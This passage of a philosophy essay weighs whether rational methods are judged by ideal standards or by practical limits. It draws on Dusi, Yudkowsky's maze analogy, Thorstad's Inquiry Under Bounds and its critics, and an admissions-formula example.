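Dusi also finds a gap in ecological rationality. Researchers usually call a method ecologically rational if it does better than a rival in the same environment, so a method that is right 30% of the time would be rational compared with one that is right 20% of the time. Dusi adds a minimum level of accuracy, probably well above 50%. That minimum makes sense for choices between two options, but not for harder problems. A doctor who picks the right diagnosis out of ten equally likely ones 40% of the time does four times as well as chance but would still fall below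 it.

Dusi makes a similar mistake when he calls take-the-best unreliable wherever the cues are more equal in importance. If a weighted sum were right 75% of the time there and take-the-best 65%, take-the-best would be the worse method, but it would still be right more often than wrong.

Judging a method by its environment also requires deciding how narrowly to define that environment. Stuart could say that the formula is reliable for applicants in general but not for applicants with Jones's courses, school and letters. If he adds enough details, Jones will be the only applicant in that environment, and there will be no record of how well the formula works there. A narrower environment is useful only if it still contains enough past cases to test the method.

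### A standard that isn't a procedure

Some of the dispute comes from confusing a standard with a set of instructions. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes "toolbox" thinkers from "law" thinkers. Toolbox thinkers collect methods for different situations and distrust the idea of a single best way. Law thinkers believe that some facts about what is best hold in every situation, even if nobody can act on them directly.

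Yudkowsky's example is a maze, which has a shortest path whether or not anyone knows it. A person who can't remember their route can walk with their left hand on the wall, which leads to the exit if connected walls join the exit to the entrance. Even if the maze's owner truthfully tells them that a right turn is on the shortest path, they may be wiser to turn left, because crossing to another wall even once could put them on a separate block that they circle forever. The shortest path is still the right standard for comparing routes, and it shows that a better method, such as a phone app that maps the maze, could save time.

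Overruling the left-hand rule even once in the maze can make it useless from then on, whereas overruling the admissions formula for Jones doesn't affect its prediction for the next applicant. The case against overruling the formula therefore depends on how often such decisions are wrong.

An unreachable standard can also show how much room for improvement remains. No engine that turns heat into work can be more efficient than an ideal Carnot engine, whose efficiency is 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%. An engineer whose engine reaches 35% knows that better design can add at most 15 percentage points at those temperatures, and can look for where the heat escapes.

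Yudkowsky thinks probability theory sets a similar limit on what people can learn from evidence, whichever method they use. He was responding to an online exchange about rationality. In it, Julia Galef, a writer on reasoning, said that one standard is correct in theory and people can look for tricks that bring them closer to it. The writer David Chapman then called rationality itself a bag of tricks, and later wondered whether an unachievable standard is a good thing.

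Yudkowsky accepts that law thinkers can go wrong by forgetting their assumptions. For example, the shortest path isn't the best one for someone in a wheelchair if it includes stairs.

The comparison with a maze is weakest where probabilities are unknown. Anyone with a map can measure which path is shortest, but updating by the rules of probability gives the best expected result only according to the probabilities a person starts with. If those are badly wrong, someone using a rough rule may predict better. Gigerenzer could accept all the mathematics and still say that it can't be used to find the best forecast when nobody knows what probabilities to start from.

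### Which limits excuse an error?

Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) builds on Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what to believe or prefer, and procedural rationality, which concerns how to find out. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, on The Brains Blog, Thorstad explains that the right inquiry is the one with the most expected value, given the person's evidence. Value includes knowledge, understanding, and goods such as health and wealth. To be rational, people must also choose the inquiry for the reasons that make it right.

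Thorstad judges the belief separately from the inquiry that produced it. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* gives the example of someone estimating when George Washington was born. They might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move earlier as they think of reasons to do so. If they stop at 1740, they are eight years too late, and people who use this method tend to err towards the starting point. More thought might have removed the error but not been worth the time. For such cases, Part 5 of the series suggests blaming the belief and not the person, because only an irrational inquiry could have avoided the error.

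The stakes also matter. Thorstad would defend someone who quickly concludes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who quickly concludes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both are guesses based on what is typical, but the second risks much more harm.

If limits can justify errors, people might use them to excuse any error. The philosopher Jennifer Carr argues that there is no principled way to decide which limits count. Most people would accept a small memory as a reason to expect less of someone, but not overconfidence. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that only the fixed structure of a person's mind counts, such as the capacity of their working memory. Overconfidence doesn't count, because the person could have reasoned their way to a different belief with the same mind. He compares these fixed limits to the physical limits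 that explain why nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder.

This matches most of Carr's examples, though Thorstad doesn't claim the line is perfectly sharp. An ingrained habit of reasoning may be as hard to change during a decision as the size of one's memory. It may be fairer to blame the person for not working on the habit earlier, if they had the chance.

In the discussion of Thorstad's book that follows Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Z Quanbeck objects that most of the reasoning Thorstad meant to defend is irrational by his own theory. If the right inquiry is the one with the most value for everyone, people who read celebrity gossip should probably be finding out how to do more good, so they are irrational however sensible their shortcuts are. Quanbeck would add separate standards, so that someone can reason well about a question that wasn't worth asking.

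Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good without being the best, and that rationality could come in degrees. He also thinks separate standards could demand even more. For example, he would learn more if he read philosophy while brushing his teeth, but he would rather not. This doesn't fully answer Quanbeck, because showing that a shortcut answers a question efficiently doesn't show that the person should have been asking it.

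Another contributor, Alexandra Peláez, makes the related point that a person who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting their time but can still check sources and weigh counter-evidence well or badly. Thorstad answers that his theory can allow for this, because being good as an inquiry is different from being something a person ought to do.

### What to believe, which method to use and whom to blame

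Suppose the committee admits Smith, but Jones would have been the better student. Beavis may still have used a better method than Stuart, even though Stuart had the right answer. Similarly, a walker in a maze can be right to follow the left-hand wall even when it leads away from the shortest path.

A committee member who had no way of knowing about the research on formulas doesn't deserve blame for relying on judgment, but one who should have known about it might. People can also use a good method for a bad reason. At the end of Bishop's story, Beavis says he needs a nap. If that were his only reason for using the formula, his choice would be right but not rational under Thorstad's theory. Bishop and Trout similarly say that a reliable method isn't enough for excellent reasoning if someone adopted it through wishful thinking.

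The two sides do conflict over beliefs that break the rules of probability but come from a good method. Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If the same is true of beliefs, the person with the rain tickets could be rational in believing that rain is 60% likely and that dry weather is also 60% likely. A defender of the Standard Picture can't accept this, but could accept Thorstad's position in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, on which the inquiry was rational but the beliefs may not be.

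This disagreement has little effect on what the person should do next. Once they notice that their two estimates add to 120%, correcting them takes seconds and could save them 20 cents, so both sides would tell them to do it. Both sides could also agree that a shortcut is sometimes only an excuse. If the admissions office already had records of 5,000 past students and a program that would fit a better formula in a minute, Beavis could no longer defend adding two ranks by saying it saves time.
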